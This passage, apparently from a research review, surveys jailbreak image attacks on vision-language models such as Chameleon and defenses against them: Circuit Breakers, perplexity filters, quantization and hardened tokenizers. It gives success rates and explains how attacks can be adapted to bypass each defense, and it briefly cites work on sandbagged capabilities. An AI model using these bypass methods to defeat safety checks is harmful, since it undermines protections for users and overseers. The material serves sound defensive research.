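Similarity between models also matters for images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 adapter-based models. The images always jailbroke the model they were made for, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on others. Transfer didn't improve when that model shared an image encoder or a language model with the target, or when one image was optimized on eight models at once.

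Images did transfer partially between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical weights and one received some extra training data, an image made on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. The effect gradually disappeared with more training on the same data. An image optimized on eight close relatives of a target scored near the maximum on most targets, but an attacker would rarely have that many for a closed model. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) likewise found that standard jailbreak images barely transfer between fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, though its own method, designed for such model families, transfers well.

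Schaeffer and colleagues said that they had failed to find transferable images, not that none exist. Two papers from 2026 justify that caution. One of them, *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reports improved transfer across three models when the images are no longer optimized for a fixed opening to the reply. It attributes the earlier failures mainly to objectives that target too specific a reply.

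Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They made one image on a single Qwen model and tested it on five other adapter-based models. The average success rate rose from 6% to 52% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 41% to 71% on a second benchmark. Part of the gain comes from the wording of the request, which the attack also changes. On four of those models, the AdvBench success rate was about 25% with the new wording alone and 58% with the image added.

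These results weaken any general claim that jailbreak images don't transfer. The Chameleon images were optimized to make the model begin its response with fixed text, the kind of objective that He and colleagues criticize, so their failure on other models may be partly due to the method. It is unclear whether the newer objectives would help on a model with discrete image tokens, since they still need a usable gradient.

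Attacks made on other models can also work on Chameleon. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produced pairs of ordinary pictures and readable text by attacking the adapter-based MiniGPT-4, then tested them on Chameleon. The pairs succeeded for 75% of 100 AdvBench requests, against 16% with no attack and 22% for an older method that also uses readable images. The team judged the responses by hand and counted only harmful content that was relevant and actionable.

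The 75% isn't comparable with the 47.5% for gradient images, because the requests and the judging differ and the attacker may rewrite the text. It also doesn't show how much the pictures contributed. But the attack needed neither Chameleon's weights nor a way around its tokenizer. A picture of a recognizable scene also keeps its meaning when a different model processes it, unlike an optimized pattern, which depends on the details of the model it was made for.

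## How defenses fared, and whether tokenization is itself a defense

Rando and colleagues also attacked a version of Chameleon-7B protected by Circuit Breakers, a defense they had trained only on text, to see whether it would also stop jailbreak images. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) had introduced the method four months earlier in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It is meant to work after a jailbreak has got past the model's refusal, by disrupting the model's internal activations as soon as it starts to produce harmful content.

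### How Circuit Breakers work

The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. The original model and the copy both process each text, and the training compares their activations in a few chosen layers. If $r$ stands for the original's activations and $r'$ for the copy's, the loss is

$$L = c_s \max\left(0, \cos(r_{\text{harm}}, r'_{\text{harm}})\right) + c_r \lVert r_{\text{safe}} - r'_{\text{safe}} \rVert_2$$

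The first term pushes the copy's activations on harmful text away from the original's until the two are perpendicular. The second keeps the copy's activations on all other text unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely gives a harmful answer, so training would have little to disrupt. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the harmful requests from training examples and keeping the answers. The trained copy learns to break down on harmful answers whatever the prompt, and the developer needs no examples of jailbreaks. This is also a reason to expect text-only training to help against jailbreak images, since Chameleon's answer is text whether or not the prompt includes an image.

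In its developers' own tests on Llama 3, the defense cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and lowered scores on standard benchmarks by less than 1%. It also reduced compliance by 84% under a gradient-based image attack on LLaVA-NeXT, an adapter-based model, though the training data in that case included images.

### Results on Chameleon

For each of the 80 test prompts, Rando and colleagues optimized a new image and a new GCG string directly on the defended model. As before, they tested the images with the shortcut instead of quantization.

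| Direct attack | Unsafe, no defense | Unsafe, Circuit Breakers | Refusals, Circuit Breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| GCG | 63.8% | 10.0% | 37.5% |

The defense stopped nearly all attacks, and it stopped image attacks at least as well as text attacks. GCG, the text attack, still worked on eight prompts, the embedding images on three, and the 1-hot images on none. The difference between GCG and the 1-hot images is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GCG and the embedding images could be.

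Universal attacks did little better. The columns give the number of prompts used for optimization:

| Universal attack, Circuit Breakers | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 20 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 0.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The best universal embedding image worked on eight prompts, while the direct embedding images worked on only three (3.8%). An attacker who can pick a different image for each prompt could always reuse the universal one, so direct images can succeed more often than that, and the search evidently missed some that work.

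Embedding images also require the attacker to bypass the model's tokenizer, and anyone who can do that could retrain the model to remove the defense. The GCG and 1-hot results matter more for a company that hosts a defended Chameleon with its tokenizer intact.

The researchers' scoring method probably lowered the defended rates somewhat. They found that Circuit Breakers often made the model produce gibberish full of special characters, which the judge sometimes rated as unsafe. They therefore didn't count a response from the defended model as a success if it had more than 15 special characters, not including common punctuation such as commas and periods. The rule is sensible, but it could also exclude a real harmful answer that contains code or heavy formatting. They don't report how many responses it removed, and they didn't apply it to the undefended model.

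About a third of the responses to images and at least half of those to GCG were neither refusals nor counted as harmful, compared with about 17% without an attack. For GCG, this fits the intended mechanism, in which the attack gets past the refusal but the answer then becomes incoherent. But some of the protection may come from damage to the model. The researchers write that the defense often makes models "unusable", and they report no test of the defended Chameleon on harmless requests.

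### Attacks adapted to the defense

A larger problem is that the researchers don't report changing the attack's loss for the defended model. The loss measures only how likely the model is to open with compliance, and Circuit Breakers are designed to let the opening pass and disrupt what follows. Zou and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the start of a harmful answer and having the model continue it. This worked 84.9% of the time on the original Llama 3 but only 3.3% on the defended one. An image that made the opening certain would put the model in much the same position, so the search could reach a perfect loss and still fail to produce a harmful answer.

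Changing the objective makes a large difference in text attacks. When Geisler and colleagues used GCG to attack a Llama 3 model defended with Circuit Breakers, optimizing for the usual target opening succeeded about 2% of the time. Rewarding harmful responses directly raised the success rate to 23%, and to 50% in their best setting.

Attackers who adapted more thoroughly got past Circuit Breakers on every request they tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of these defenses were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The team, which included Florian Tramèr from the Chameleon study, chose a method to suit each defense and didn't restrict the attacker's computing budget. They checked the successes against Circuit Breakers by hand. These were text attacks on a language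 model, so they don't measure how well adapted images would work on Chameleon, but they show that a low success rate for an unadapted attack is weak evidence that Circuit Breakers is robust.

Later evidence is less direct. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied how to recover abilities that a model hides. It found that Circuit Breakers defeated the paper's method, which applies one fixed edit to the model's activations, but noted that earlier attacks optimized separately for each input had broken the defense. The Chameleon results fit the finding about fixed edits, because removing the refusal direction is also a fixed edit, and its success rate fell from 81.3% to 5.0% under Circuit Breakers.

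In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), Circuit Breakers raised the share of safe responses on 100 GCG prompts from 44% to 74% for a Mistral model but lowered it from 84% to 65% for Llama 3. The paper proposes a competing defense, and it describes Circuit Breakers as steering activations toward a fixed refusal direction, which isn't how the original method works. It may have tested a different version, so the drop on Llama 3 is weak evidence against the original.

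### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter checks the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a sequence of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. GCG strings usually look like random fragments of words and symbols, so they tend to have high perplexity. A filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

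Chameleon was trained to predict image tokens as well as text, so the same perplexity formula works for its images. Rando and colleagues compared the perplexity of prompts containing a jailbreak image with the average for prompts containing one of 50 harmless images. The jailbreak images lowered the average perplexity per token by 1.08 to 1.29. The direct GCG strings raised it by 2.51 compared with the same prompts without a string.

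A filter that looks only for high perplexity would therefore miss the images. One that also rejected unusually low values might catch them, depending on how much harmless images vary. The researchers don't report that variation or the usual perplexity, so it's hard to tell whether a drop of 1.1 is unusual. They also didn't test a filter with a set threshold or count the harmless prompts it would wrongly reject.

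The image and text perplexities aren't directly comparable, because an image prompt's average covers 1,024 image tokens, whose typical perplexity may be very different from that of text. For the embedding images, the perplexity presumably describes the tokens that the real tokenizer assigns, and those tokens don't jailbreak the model. The 1-hot images are better evidence that a working jailbreak image can get past a perplexity filter.

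Text attacks can also be hard to detect. The universal GCG strings optimized on 1, 10 and 20 prompts raised perplexity by 0.86, 0.14 and 3.02, respectively. A filter strict enough to catch an increase of 0.14 would probably reject many harmless prompts. Zou and colleagues describe perplexity filters as effective only against attackers who don't adapt to them, since an attacker can search for text that jailbreaks the model and has low perplexity. Image attacks seem to pass these filters without such a search.

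### Can quantization protect a model?

Quantization blocks the ordinary gradient attack, so a developer might add it to a model as a defense. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025; NDSS 2026) adds it to the design of LLaVA-1.5, an adapter-based model, by inserting a codebook of 16,000 entries between the image encoder and the language model. A second codebook of 128 entries classifies the whole picture, and the system rejects pictures in categories such as weapons or pornography.

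Q-MLLM gave no harmful response to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench under the gradient attack ImgJP, even with unlimited image distortion. That is a defense success rate of 100%, compared with 26.2% for LLaVA-1.5. Against another gradient attack, Q-MLLM resisted on 39 of 40 prompts, and it answered the remaining one even without an image.

Zhao and colleagues credit the blocked gradient for this result. The defense therefore closely resembles those that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. The Q-MLLM paper reports no attack designed around a substitute gradient, and it cites neither Athalye and colleagues nor Rando and colleagues. Its stated limitations mention only attacks that use random search. But to train the codebooks, the team used an approximation to pass gradients through quantization, and an attacker could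 use the same approximation.

The paper's loss curves don't quite fit its explanation. If the gradient were exactly zero, the loss would stay flat from the first step, but it fell for about 250 steps before levelling off. Some gradient apparently reached the pixels, perhaps because the approximation from training was still active during the attack. If so, the 100% is better evidence than it first seems, because the model withstood an attack that used a crude substitute gradient. But the paper doesn't explain the fall, and an attack that stalls early may need better tuning.

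Quantization did not protect Chameleon in this way, since the 1-hot images still jailbroke the released model on nearly half the prompts. Q-MLLM quantizes a different kind of image feature, so it could be harder to attack, but showing that would require the same kind of test.

Blocking gradients also doesn't stop attacks that don't use them. Zhao and colleagues used two benchmarks whose images express harmful requests through written words or generated pictures. The 7B model refused all the requests in plain text but failed to refuse about 3.5% when they came with images. Quantization preserves enough of the picture's meaning for some of these attacks to work.

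### Small perturbations and hardened tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several models with discrete image tokens and found them easy to mislead. Unlike the jailbreak experiments, their study and a later medical one measured wrong answers, captions or diagnoses caused by small changes to an image. Neither tested whether an unlimited distortion can stop a safety-trained model from refusing. Causing a wrong answer is easier because a model can be wrong in many ways, but the limit on distortion makes the attack harder. The results are useful here mainly because they show whether gradients can get past quantization at all.

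Quantization gave little protection to one of the models, UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok tokenizer with Llama 2. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures was 66.9% without an attack. It fell to 6.4% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The researchers then hardened the tokenizer by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images generated along the way:

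$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \lVert h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The inner maximization looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the encoder's vectors furthest from their original values. The outer minimization adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to keep those vectors in place. Only the encoder changes, so the codebook and the language model can stay as they are, and the training images need no labels. The average scores show how the largest change allowed during training affects the result:

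| UniTok tokenizer | No attack | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Hardened at 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Hardened at 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Hardened at 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

The tokenizer hardened at 8/255 recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points. The attacks were run through the whole model, including the hardened tokenizer, so the improvement is more convincing than one measured with attack images made before the hardening. The result still applies only to small changes to an image. A jailbreaker who doesn't care what the image looks like can go far beyond 8/255, and the study gives no reason to expect the hardening to work there.

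The team also made the original model write captions of the attacker's choice, including a request to transfer money to an account. This is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker specifies the text. The hardened tokenizer resisted these attacks in the examples they show, but they don't report a success rate.

The medical study is less encouraging about hardening. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays and on retinal and skin lesion photographs. They measured diagnostic accuracy by AUC, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and 0.5 for guessing. In one setup, the tokenizer's decoder turned the tokens back into an image, and a separate classifier diagnosed it.

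Three of their six defenses fine-tuned the encoder, the decoder or both. Against attack images that ignored the defense, these defenses scored between 0.858 and 0.996. When the researchers used BPDA to attack the defended systems directly, the scores fell to about zero, meaning the classifier got almost every ranking backwards. The exception was FSQ, a tokenizer that rounds numbers to fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook. It kept scores of 0.014 to 0.781 on two of the three datasets.

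Loughzali and colleagues adapted the encoder defense from Bhagwatkar and colleagues' method, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned on only 128 images and used a different training objective, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used ImageNet, which has more than a million images. The classifier in the medical setup was also so fragile that attacking it directly, without a tokenizer, drove its AUC to zero, which limited how much a better tokenizer could help.

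The medical study also casts doubt on the Q-MLLM paper's argument that small changes rarely push a vector into another codebook cell. On the three tokenizers with learned codebooks, small changes switched more than 95% of the tokens, often without doing harm. On LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images, two attacks each switched nearly all the tokens, but one left 98% of the answers correct and the other left 1% correct. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how well a tokenizer resists attack. The harmful attack had moved the encoder's vectors about twice as far as the other one.

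The researchers tested the defenses on only 128 images per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, but a drop from above 0.85 to about zero is too large to be due to chance. They didn't test any of the defenses on LLaVA-Med, the only model in the study that generates text.
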